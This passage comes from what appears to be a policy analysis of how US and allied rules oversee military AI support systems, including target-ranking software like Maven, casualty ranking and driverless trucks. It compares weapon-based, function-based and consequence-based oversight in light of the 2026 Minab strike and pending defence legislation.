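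That pace averages about one target every three minutes, but teams working in parallel could have spent longer on each. Five teams working around the clock could have spent 14 minutes on each target, and 50 teams nearly two and a half hours. Planners may also have prepared many of the targets long before the war. Nobody outside the military can tell how carefully people checked the targets without knowing the number of reviewers and the age of the target files.

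Congress also doesn't seem to know whether a person always approves strikes. Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said he lacked a detailed enough view to know and was not looking for that much detail, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*.

The Pentagon holds that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for any AI tool. In a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the department also maintained that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the directive does not require a human in the loop, even for weapons.

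### What press accounts add

The United States reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times as many as it could have processed before Maven, according to Just Security. The monitoring group Airwars counted 17,000 targets of American and Israeli forces over 40 days. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* describes the scale and pace as new, rather than the use of AI itself.

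Reports about what the software did disagree less than their headlines suggest. The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's language model Claude worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest, but did not directly create targets. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) argues that human judgment remained central to targeting, but accepts that AI changed how that judgment works.

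On the first day of the war, 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead, most of them children, range from about 150 to 175. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Central Command declined in March to say whether AI had played a part, citing the pending investigation. By late October, the Pentagon had not published its findings.

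Unofficial explanations have changed over time. Semafor's sources blamed people, and its report noted that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. In July, CNN's sources said that the targeting platform had alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the internal review, who listed old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI among the causes. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) repeats that list, but its headline mentions only AI.

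Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. Retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). If all of this is true, staff accepted a recommendation from the platform and ignored a warning from the same platform. That would mean people under pressure were trusting the software selectively, following it when it sped up their work and overruling it when it slowed them down.

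In October 2019, during the American raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died, and their friend Barakat, a farm labourer, lost an arm. Shabibi reports that the military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

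Shabibi also examined American strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. The companion article, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, emphasises the increase in deaths. That increase does not establish that Maven caused the harm, because the military has not revealed which strikes used it and the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017. Shabibi's finding is stronger as evidence against the claim that AI has already made targeting safer.

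### Israel's systems in Gaza

The Israeli army has confirmed that it uses a system called the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other sites to attack. In November 2023 the army said the system helped it produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the system generated 100 targets a day in 2021, whereas the army had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza.

The claims about a second system, Lavender, come mainly from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to *+972 Magazine* for an April 2024 article. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that a sample check found about 10% of the marks were wrong. They also said that staff sometimes spent only 20 seconds on a target, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. At that rate, one person could review all 37,000 people in about 206 hours.

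The army replied that it does not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The two sides disagree about the facts as well as how to classify Lavender. Even if Lavender is only a database, 20 seconds would be too short for an independent examination.

### The revised American doctrine

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported, based on internal documents, that the Pentagon had approved a new version of its targeting doctrine in April. The department has not released it. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, writes that the change opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets.

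Outlets that relayed the story disagree on how far the doctrine goes. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, on a software company's blog, reports that commanders have already gone from initiating strikes to monitoring strikes that AI initiates. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) presents this shift as a future possibility and quotes the doctrine's statement that humans initiate actions under the current rules. Sputnik is Russian state media, so its reporting calls for caution, but the quotation is consistent with what American officials say in public. The Sputnik article also includes a Joint Staff spokesperson's comment that the revision followed years of study.

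If the Pentagon did move to strikes that AI initiates and a person can only stop, the arrangement would count as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system under the directive. It would then need senior review unless an exemption applied. But the Pentagon would first have to accept that the software was part of a weapon system.

### How far people defer to a machine

In experiments, people often follow a machine's advice when they have good reason not to. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task, with or without an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, students who had it missed the problem 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though their gauges contradicted it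 and the researchers had told them the gauges were reliable.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) tested how a robot's advice affects decisions to kill. In two experiments, more than 500 people in total saw a quick series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then had to recall the label of one image and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave random advice, and participants could change their decision. When the advice contradicted their decision, they reversed it 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

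Knowledge of AI may help people judge its advice, though a little knowledge may make their judgement worse. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, then offered them advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly reluctant to use its advice. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

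None of these participants was a targeting officer with training, colleagues and legal duties, so the percentages may not apply in a headquarters. But some evidence does come from the field. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both people aboard. The British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide and had trained to trust the system. The Patriot was plainly a weapon, so classing a system as a weapon does not by itself prevent this kind of error.

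Deferring to a model can be the right choice. If it is right more often than the analysts, people who overrule it at random will kill more civilians. The danger is that people accept errors that someone with enough time and independent information would have caught. For most real strikes, nobody has published how often this happens.

### Proposals to widen the definition

In July 2026 CSIS proposed that the Pentagon treat the whole AI-enabled chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system in its own right. It argues that the decision to kill is moving from the drone to the software that commands many drones, and expects that this software will soon select and engage targets without an operator. In the same paper, CSIS also urges the Pentagon to build such software quickly, measure where it fails and start experimenting with autonomy in training.

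The proposed definition excludes system E as long as a commander actually makes the decision, unless the approval step is only a setting that somebody can switch off. In that case, the software may already be "capable of" selecting and engaging targets by itself, much as the Altius drones are.

Just Security published a more modest proposal the same month. Under it, the Pentagon would keep its definitions but explain how they apply to new cases, including AI agents that plan several steps and offer commanders courses of action. This could settle the status of system E without a new category of weapon. However, the Pentagon could state clearly that planning tools are not weapons, and critics would object because that would leave the tools outside the directive.

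Congress is considering broader wording than either. The House's version of the annual defence bill would have the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions on the use of force. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, this includes planning, target development and choosing weapons. Section 1647 of the Senate version would require reviews of targeting AI before fielding, and training for staff to question or override its outputs. When *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the bills in mid-October, the full House had passed its version, but the Senate version had passed only in committee.

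The table applies the wording to five kinds of software:

| Software | Directive today | CSIS definition | House wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders drones to strike without approval | Probably covered, as part of the drones' weapon system | Covered | Covered |
| System E, which ranks targets for a commander | Uncertain | Not covered while the commander decides | Covered |
| AI that keeps friendly aircraft apart | Not covered | Not covered | Arguable |
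| AI that forecasts ammunition deliveries | Not covered | Not covered | Arguable |
| Secure messaging without AI | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

### Ordinary command software

Critics of a wider definition can point to Delta, the Ukrainian army's battlefield software. According to CSIS, volunteers began it in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in Donbas, and it later gained drone coordination, live video with AI analysis and secure messaging to meet wartime needs. It is hard to say when Delta would have become a weapon. If the whole system counted as one, developers might have to put a better map or a new chat function through testing designed for munitions, which would delay both for soldiers.

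CSIS's formal definition mostly avoids this problem, as the table shows. But its looser wording, about any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, could cover much ordinary command software. The House wording has a similar problem, since a forecast that ammunition will arrive late can materially influence a decision to attack. However, the House text also directs the Pentagon to sort AI systems into categories with different limits, so a delivery forecast need not be treated like system E.

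Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, supports legislation but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that controls should not constrain AI unnecessarily. He worries that officials will be slow to loosen restrictions as the software improves. Such a delay could lead to more deaths if the newer version is better at recognising a school.

### When approval is a formality

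The usual reason for leaving system E out of weapons rules is that a person approves every strike. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is whether AI supports or controls the chain from finding a target to striking it. But support can become control with no change to the software if the people in charge stop rejecting its suggestions. Witnesses warned Congress in September that human approval may not ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). In a letter published by ARI, an advocacy group, a coalition asks that operators have enough time and information for "genuine judgment" and do not rubber-stamp recommendations.

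This reply also counts against the narrow version of CSIS's proposal. A definition that excludes software whenever a person approves the target gives developers a reason to add an approval button, even if nobody has time to use it properly.

A bipartisan bill from July would, for five years, require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Since Minab, Central Command has instead tightened its procedures and used more AI to check intelligence, as The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports. Either check could fail if it draws on the same old information as the recommendation. An AI tool with a new photograph might have found the school that a human analyst with a ten-year-old one would have missed.

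The Pentagon could measure how often officers catch wrong targets at the approval step. Airport security services insert images of weapons into baggage scans to see whether screeners notice them. A headquarters could do the same in exercises by adding known schools and clinics to system E's list and recording how many the officers reject. If the officers approve most of them, the approval step is not a reason to exempt the software from review.

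## Rules based on a system's task and possible harm

From October 2024 to June 2026, American officials could regulate target-ranking software without deciding whether it was a weapon. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covered AI in weapon systems, and a White House framework covered other national security AI whose errors could do serious harm. The framework was a consequence-based rule, which applied depending on what a system's output was used for and what might go wrong.

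### What the October 2024 framework covered

The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) ordered officials to write these rules. The resulting *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2024) took effect the same day. It applied to AI in "national security systems". By law, these are information systems used for intelligence, for commanding forces or as part of a weapon, and others critical to directly carrying out military missions. The last group excludes routine business systems, such as those for payroll and logistics.

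Under the framework, AI was "high-impact" if its output was "a principal basis" for a decision or action that could create significant risks, including risks to safety or human rights. The test did not mention force or targets. A system could meet it even if a person had to approve the decision, because the system's output could still be a principal basis for that person's decision. System B, the casualty-ranking software, would meet the test if medics usually followed its list. A developer could argue that the list was only one input among many, and the framework did not specify how much reliance was enough.

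For some uses, agencies had to presume a high impact if the AI controlled or "significantly influence[d]" the outcome, which is easier to show. One such use was classifying a person as a suspected terrorist or other threat in a way that could affect that person's safety. An American version of Lavender, as the anonymous Israeli officers described it, would have fallen under this presumption. System E, which ranks possible targets for a commander, might not have if it ranked only vehicles and buildings. It should still have met the general test, since a wrong entry can lead to a strike on the wrong people.

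Oddly, the framework's treatment of system A, the supply truck, depended partly on where it was used. The framework's list of uses presumed to be high-impact, borrowed from the civilian government's AI rules of the time, included self-driving vehicles. But the presumption applied only if the activity was in the United States, affected "U.S. persons" or concerned immigration. A driverless army truck was therefore presumed to be high-impact in Texas, but might not be in a foreign village. Officials still had to apply the general test to the truck abroad. A vehicle that can kill a pedestrian ought to meet that test, but without the presumption officials had more room to decide that it didn't.

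A separate category protected federal personnel, including soldiers. It applied when AI was "a significant basis" for a decision with serious effects on them, and it presumed that AI influencing their health diagnoses or outcomes had such effects. The category fit the Americans on the casualty list well, but a wounded prisoner or villager on the same list had only the general protections.

| System | Which policy applied before June 2026? | Why |
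|---|---|---|
| A: supply truck | Framework, if its driving software used AI and the truck counted as a national security system | An error could kill someone |
| B: casualty ranking | Framework, probably under both categories | Medics may rely on the list, and soldiers are on it |
| C: drone jammer | Directive, if it was a weapon; otherwise probably the framework | It could bring a drone down on people |
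| D: sponge-round turret | Directive | It is an autonomous weapon |
| E: target ranking | Directive, if it was part of a weapon system; otherwise the framework | A commander may rely on its ranking |
| F: loitering munition | Directive | It is an autonomous weapon |

The framework expressly left AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09, and applied where the directive's coverage ended. If lawyers had decided that system E was separate from any weapon, the framework's testing rules would have applied to it instead of the directive's. A service would likewise have gained little by classing its jammer as electronic equipment. Classification still mattered because the two policies had different requirements, but it no longer decided whether a system received any special check.

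### What agencies had to do

Agencies had 180 days, until late April 2025, to start following minimum practices for high-impact AI. They first had to write down what the AI was for, why it suited the job better than the alternatives, how it might fail and whether its data were good enough. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, agencies were not supposed to use the AI.

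Agencies then had to test the system in a realistic setting and, "to the extent practicable", have someone not directly involved in development evaluate it. Operators needed training in the system's limits. Agencies also had to guard against overreliance, make named people accountable and keep monitoring the system after it went into use.

Several of these duties would have filled gaps in the directive's oversight of the casualty list. Under the framework, the list's owners had to ask whether its data covered the people it would be used on, civilians as well as soldiers, and to look for large differences in accuracy between groups. They also had to watch for changes in use, such as a brigade starting to treat many more civilians.

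The additional rules for personnel would have been harder to apply on a battlefield. They required agencies to notify people and obtain their consent "as appropriate", and to offer a way to appeal where practicable. An unconscious soldier cannot respond to a notice, consent or appeal. The duty to consult the workforce looks more useful, because soldiers and medics told in advance that the software gave weight to returning men to duty could have objected before anyone was wounded.

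The evaluation was weaker than the Pentagon's senior review of weapons in one respect. The evaluator could be the agency's own chief AI officer or a testing official, and the phrase "to the extent practicable" allowed an agency to go without one. But senior reviewers see only the weapons that reach them, whereas agencies had to check every existing or planned use of AI against the framework's definition. A programme office therefore could not keep its software out of the system by never asking whether the definition applied.

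### Civilian casualty estimates

The framework was stricter about one step in targeting. It prohibited using AI to estimate civilian casualties or detect non-combatants before "kinetic action" without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. Chief AI officers could not have waived these conditions, because their power to waive rules covered only the minimum practices.

Because the rule used the word "kinetic", it did not cover jamming. If a commander relied on AI to count the people in a market below a drone, the software had to meet both conditions before the commander fired a missile at the drone, but not before the commander jammed it, although the drone might fall on those people in either case.

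Testing would not have caught every error in these estimates either, for example a low count for a school that a database lists as a barracks. The framework's data rule was more relevant to this kind of mistake because it required agencies to document whether their data came from a reliable source.

The framework was still formally in force on 28 February 2026, when American missiles hit the school in Minab. It is unclear whether the Pentagon had put the Maven targeting software through the required assessments, or whether it treated Maven as covered by the directive instead. The strike therefore doesn't show that such a rule fails when people follow it, but having one in force was not enough to prevent the strike. Reported causes included old satellite images and overreliance on AI, and the framework had provisions on data and overreliance.

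### Waivers and records

An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of the minimum practices for a particular use, for up to a year at a time. The officer had to find in writing that following the practice would increase risks to safety, privacy or civil liberties, create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. In wartime, the "unacceptable impediment" ground could apply to almost any urgently needed system.

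The officer could not delegate this power and had to report each waiver to the head of the department and the president's national security adviser within three days. The defence secretary was to publish the total number of waivers every year. Agencies also had to send the national security adviser an annual inventory of their high-impact uses, including those with waivers, and describe the benefits and risks of each.

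These records go beyond what the Pentagon's directive requires for systems it excludes, but they went mostly to executive branch officials. When the memorandum appeared, Just Security argued that Congress and close allies should find out how the executive branch was carrying it out. A published count of waivers would help them only a little. Ten waivers for translation software matter much less than one for the casualty list, and the total would not show what each waiver was for.

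### The rescission and the missing middle

On 5 June 2026, in NSPM-11, the White House rescinded the parent memorandum "and associated guidance". That phrase almost certainly covers the framework, which was written to carry out a section of the memorandum, although NSPM-11 does not name it. The White House justified the change by saying that earlier administrations had imposed "undue bureaucracy" and slowed the adoption of AI.

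NSPM-11 addresses safety by calling for AI that is reliable, robust and controllable. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor and correct a system. It also gave officials until early October to propose standard testing methods and a joint strategy for managing AI risk, and it provides for a national security AI test range if Congress funds it.

But the memorandum sets no threshold at which an agency must assess a system before using it, and no rule against using one whose risks exceed its benefits. Its section on accountability deals with free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. EPIC, a privacy group, accused the memorandum of giving these issues only "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The issues are serious for Americans, but addressing them would do little to protect a foreign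 pedestrian from an autonomous supply truck.

NSPM-11 may also weaken companies' role as an informal check on faulty systems. Agencies must ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or materially change AI that troops depend on. This makes sense for a commander who can't have software switched off in the middle of a battle. But a company that discovers its casualty-ranking model is missing internal bleeding would also need officials' approval before it could withdraw or repair the model.

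The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security policy for such systems, was to issue the replacement with the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) by 3 September 2026. It is unclear whether they have done so. Some of the committee's policies circulate only inside government, and NSPM-11 also ordered a classified annex, so the new rules could be in force without a public text. The rescission took effect at once, so for at least some time neither the old framework nor its successor applied.

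### The civilian test in M-25-21

Under NSPM-11, the replacement should be as consistent as appropriate with OMB memorandum M-25-21, the rules the Trump administration issued in April 2025 for AI in the rest of the government.

M-25-21 classes AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Its list of concerns includes human health. Under the memorandum, AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. A commander's approval exempts system E from senior review under Directive 3000.09, but would not exempt it from a military version of this test.

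It also presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including the movement of robots or vehicles that could seriously injure people, and the assessment or treatment of patients. Both the truck and the casualty list would probably qualify. An agency can rebut the presumption if the use does not meet the definition.

High-impact AI needs testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, trained operators, human oversight and a way for affected people to seek a remedy. The assessment includes an independent review within the agency and a signed acceptance of the risk. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the AI. As under the 2024 framework, an agency's chief AI officer can waive one of these requirements after finding in writing that following it would raise overall risks or unacceptably impede critical operations.

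M-25-21 does not apply to national security systems, so two identical driverless Army trucks can fall under different rules. If one moves spare parts around a depot in Ohio, that is routine logistics and M-25-21 should apply. If the other carries shells to a battery at the front and its software is critical to the mission, it is part of a national security system and M-25-21 doesn't apply. Until the replacement policy takes effect, the truck in the more dangerous place is subject to fewer AI rules, though both must still meet the military safety standard, MIL-STD-882E.

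A replacement modelled closely on M-25-21 would remove that difference. But the instruction to align the two only "to the extent appropriate" allows a much lighter version. Some of the civilian rules would also need changes, because appeals and public feedback make sense for a benefits office but not for a truck under fire.

### These rules apply only to AI

Under a consequence-based rule for AI, officials must still decide that a system is AI before they ask what harm it could do. Some dangerous autonomous machines may not count as AI, in which case the rule would not cover them.

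OMB's guidance does not count a system as AI if its behaviour depends only on rules that people wrote. An automated blood pump that calculates its flow from a fixed formula would probably be excluded, however dangerous a false reading may be. A pump that learned the same job from patient records would count as AI. The unmanned K-MAX helicopter that crashed in Afghanistan might also have been excluded, because it flew a planned route.

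One reasonable argument for the exclusion is that trained models need more testing than written rules. Engineers can inspect a written rule and predict what it will do, but a trained model may fail in ways that nobody can find by reading its code. Other reviewers also cover some of the simpler machines, such as the Food and Drug Administration for pumps. But with the exclusion, these policies regulate software by how it is built as well as by how dangerous it is. MIL-STD-882E comes closer to a rule based only on consequences, because engineers using it start with the accident and then ask what kind of software might cause it.

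### The Pentagon's AI principles

The Pentagon's ethical principles of February 2020 apply to all its AI, in combat and elsewhere. They call for AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Governability is the most concrete of the five. It requires engineers to build systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that can be switched off if they act in unintended ways.

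The principles have no threshold, so they cover both the Pentagon's payroll software and system E. They are also so general that "appropriate levels of judgment and care" could mean an hour's study of a target or 20 seconds, depending on who decides what is appropriate. For weapons, Directive 3000.09 gives the principles some force by requiring senior reviewers to verify that plans exist to follow them. No comparable official has to verify this for the truck or the casualty list.

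The current status of the five principles is uncertain. Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy for the department dismissed earlier ideas of responsible AI as "utopian idealism", but it does not appear to have repealed them. A U.S. Senate bill refers to the department's 2022 plan for putting the principles into practice "as in effect on January 1, 2025". Drafters use such wording to refer to a fixed version of a text, whatever happens to it later, so it does not show whether the plan is still in force. The office responsible for the work was also badly short of staff in early 2026.

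The 2020 principles bind the department's staff in the sense that a superior can order them to comply, but an injured bystander could not sue over a breach, and a later secretary could withdraw the principles by memo.

### The Political Declaration

The United States also promoted similar ideas abroad through the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in February 2023. It announced a revised version that November, and dozens of other states joined. The declaration covers military AI generally, including decision-support software.

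Under one of the declaration's measures, states should ensure that senior officials oversee military AI with "high-consequence applications", which are explicitly not limited to weapons. This is close to the senior review that support systems lack. On a natural reading, it covers the casualty list and system E. It could also cover the truck, but the declaration doesn't define "high-consequence", so a government can decide that a truck doesn't qualify. Other measures call for well-defined uses, rigorous testing, training against automation bias and a way to deactivate systems that behave unexpectedly.

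The declaration is not legally binding, and it lists measures that states "should" take. For a time it had more force inside the American government than elsewhere, because the October 2024 framework instructed officials that military uses of AI "shall adhere" to the declaration's principles and measures. The rescission removed that instruction, so American programme managers now have less reason to consult the declaration, even if Washington continues to endorse it.

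### Britain's JSP 936

Britain's defence ministry published the first part of Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. This part contains directions that staff must follow. JSP 936 applies to AI across defence, from weapons to office software, and puts into practice the ethical principles the ministry adopted in 2022.

Each major defence organisation must have a senior officer responsible for AI. Teams must assess the ethical risks of their projects throughout a system's life, and more serious risks need approval from more senior people. The strictness of the process therefore depends on the risk, not on whether the system is a weapon. A British version of the casualty list could need approval at a higher level than a jammer used on an empty range.

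JSP 936 comes closest to giving all six test systems a common reviewer. But it shares the weakness of MIL-STD-882E, because the project team makes the first assessment and a low rating keeps the decision at a low level. It is also internal policy, so the ministry can amend it without a vote in Parliament, and it does not give people harmed by a system a new right to compensation.

| Rule | What triggers it | Who can waive or change it | Does it bind anyone in December 2026? |
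|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 framework | AI that is a principal basis for a decision with significant risks | Chief AI officers could waive the minimum practices | No, since the rescission in June |
| M-25-21 | AI that is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | Chief AI officers can waive the minimum practices | Yes, US agencies, but not for national security systems |
| Pentagon AI principles | Any Pentagon AI | The secretary can change them | Probably Pentagon staff |
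| Political Declaration | Military AI, with senior oversight of high-consequence uses | Each state decides how to apply it | No |
| JSP 936 | Any AI in British defence, with stricter approval for higher risks | The defence ministry can change it | Yes, the ministry's own staff |

A government can withdraw or rewrite every rule in the table without passing a law. The United States already has some legislation on military AI. LawAI's list of notable provisions in last year's defence act includes a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models and the duty to report waivers under Directive 3000.09. This year's bill could go further.

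### The Senate's framework for 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the annual defence bill on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy but would write the directive's existing review process into law. Systems would have to let people supervise them, stop them and take manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, which would help anyone investigating a mistaken strike.

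The Pentagon's independent testing office would check that the systems work in realistic conditions against adaptive enemies, a test the supply truck now lacks. But the office lost most of its civilian staff in 2025, and the Arms Control Association reports that the administration wants to cut its budget by two-thirds. A legal duty to test will achieve little if the office lacks the staff to carry it out.

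The wording suggests that the framework would extend beyond weapons. The heading of section 1647 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) mentions both autonomous weapon systems and "artificial intelligence capabilities". The committee largely followed a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, apparently the U.S. Senate's *S 4707* (2026), whose official title covers the review of both weapons and AI capabilities. The framework would therefore probably cover System E.

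It is much less certain that the framework covers the truck and the casualty list, because it is mainly about the use of force. The committee also drew on Senator Mark Kelly's U.S. Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026). The bill's central duty applies to any autonomous weapon system "or artificial intelligence capability" that the department develops, buys or operates. On its face, this includes the truck's driving software. However, the bill defines the use of force as "kinetic lethal or non-lethal military force against a target". The truck has no target, so a duty to keep people responsible for the use of force would require nothing of the truck's designers.

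Kelly's definition covers the sponge-round turret whether or not the turret is considered lethal, but it is narrower than Directive 3000.09, which also covers non-kinetic force. If Congress adopted the definition unchanged, the jammer, whose force is not kinetic, would remain subject to the directive but not to the new law's duties on the use of force.

### Two ways to collect incident reports

According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's bill would also create an incident repository to record system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository would include a driverless truck that stopped a metre from a pedestrian only if the final law ties it to AI capabilities in general rather than to the use of force.

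Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print* would create a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. MeriTalk traces the proposal to the subcommittee on cyber and information technology. Nothing in the programme's name limits it to weapons, so errors in the casualty list and errors by an AI-driven truck could both qualify. But "vulnerability" usually refers to a security flaw, and a programme run mainly by cybersecurity staff might pay less attention to a model that simply ranks patients badly.

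Under either version, accidents like the Navy's drone-boat collision might not count as AI incidents if the software involved didn't use AI in the legal sense. An anonymous source blamed that collision partly on failed communication between different companies' software. A definition that included all autonomous machines would avoid this problem.

These records should include near misses because deaths are too rare for engineers to learn much from them in time. Suppose, with invented figures, that the army wants to be 95% confident that its driverless trucks kill no more than one person per 10 million kilometres. The trucks would have to drive about 30 million kilometres without a death. A fleet of 500 trucks, each driving 20,000 kilometres a year, would take three years to cover that distance, and by then troops would depend on them.

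If there are 100 near misses for every death, a trial with 20 trucks at the same level of danger would produce about four near misses in its first year. Four cases are too few for a precise rate, but enough for engineers to look for a common cause before the army buys the other 480 trucks. The method depends on honest reporting, and crews may not record a near miss if doing so could delay their own programme.

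### Where the bill stands

Neither version is law. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) reports that the House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, after attaching an unrelated bill on voter eligibility. Eight days earlier, a motion for the Senate to take up its own bill had failed, with 50 votes in favour and 46 against, because it needed 60. Since the late 1970s, Congress has finished the defence act an average of 45 days after the fiscal year begins on 1 October, so this one is already later than usual.

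Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, reported on 3 December that Senate Majority Leader John Thune had taken a first procedural step towards combining the defence bill with a short-term funding measure that Congress needed by 11 December. Thune thought the text might appear that weekend, but the parties were still arguing over military funding and limits on operations against Iran.

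Negotiators can keep, merge or drop the AI provisions in either version. If no bill passes before the new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027, both versions expire and the committees have to start again. Democrats, who made most of the stand-alone proposals on military AI in June, will then control the House, so the new rules would not necessarily be weaker. But starting again would leave support systems dependent for at least several more months on policies that the executive can change by itself.

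## Whether function-based oversight would close the gap

Someone has to decide which fact about a system should trigger its review, whatever happens to the 2027 defence bill. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) found that official definitions emphasise different aspects of these weapons, and that governments therefore approach the legal and ethical problems differently. The choice of trigger matters even more for systems that may not be weapons.

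### The six systems under all four rules

| System | Lethality-based rule | Weapon-based rule | Targeting-function rule | Consequence-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: supply truck | Only if it covers anything able to kill | No | No | Yes, strictly where people share the road |
| B: casualty ranking | No | No | No | Yes, strictly |
| C: drone jammer | Only if it covers anything able to kill | Yes, if its owner treats it as a weapon | Yes | Yes, strictly above a town |
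| D: sponge-round turret | Only if it covers anything able to kill | Yes | Yes | Yes, strictly |
| E: target ranking | Doubtful | Uncertain | No, while a commander decides | Yes, strictly |
| F: loitering munition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, strictly |

The loitering munition is the only system in the table that every rule clearly covers. A rule about systems designed to kill covers none of the others. Changing "designed" to "able" would add the jammer, the turret and the truck, but also every army forklift. Legislators who use the broader wording therefore tend to limit it to weapons, which excludes the truck again. Neither wording covers the casualty list, because it applies no force. The target-ranking software applies none either, though a lawyer could argue that it kills through the missile it helps to aim.

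A targeting-function rule covers the jammer and the turret but not the truck or the casualty list, which only a consequence-based rule reliably covers. For the United States, a targeting-function rule would add very little, because Directive 3000.09 already covers the jammer and the turret as weapons. The main gain would be that a service could no longer exempt its jammer from the directive by calling it electronic equipment.

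A targeting-function rule would also exclude some systems that a weapon-based rule covers, such as a gun whose operator picks every target. Replacing the word "weapon" with "selects and engages targets" would therefore leave officials overseeing fewer machines. CSIS avoids this problem by proposing to widen the definition of an autonomous weapon without dropping the directive's other categories.

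The "yes" answers in the last column also depend on how the rule is written. A consequence-based rule that covers only AI could miss a dangerous machine that runs on fixed instructions, and any consequence-based rule works only if someone acknowledges the possible harm.

### The argument for change

Nobody appears to have published the case for consequence-based oversight of support systems in quite this form, so what follows is a reconstruction:

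1. Oversight should be strictest where the expected harm is greatest.
2. The labels "non-lethal" and "not a weapon" predict harm poorly.
3. Oversight should therefore not depend on those labels.

Expected harm means the chance of each kind of harm multiplied by its severity, added up over all the times people use the system.

The nearest published argument is *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues. They would regulate each weapon according to the likelihood and severity of the harm it could do, weighed against how much risk the international community will accept. A highly unpredictable weapon with a negligible effect might then be acceptable. But they define autonomous weapons as machines that exert kinetic force, so their scheme covers the turret and the loitering munition but none of the other four systems.

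For accidents, it is close to common sense that oversight should follow expected harm, but it should count only the harm that a review could prevent. Suppose a fleet of driverless trucks will kill 15 people over its life, and human drivers would have killed 30. The trucks are already an improvement, but a review that found the fault behind a fifth of the deaths would still save three people. A review may prevent little harm if engineers already understand a system well, even if the system is dangerous.

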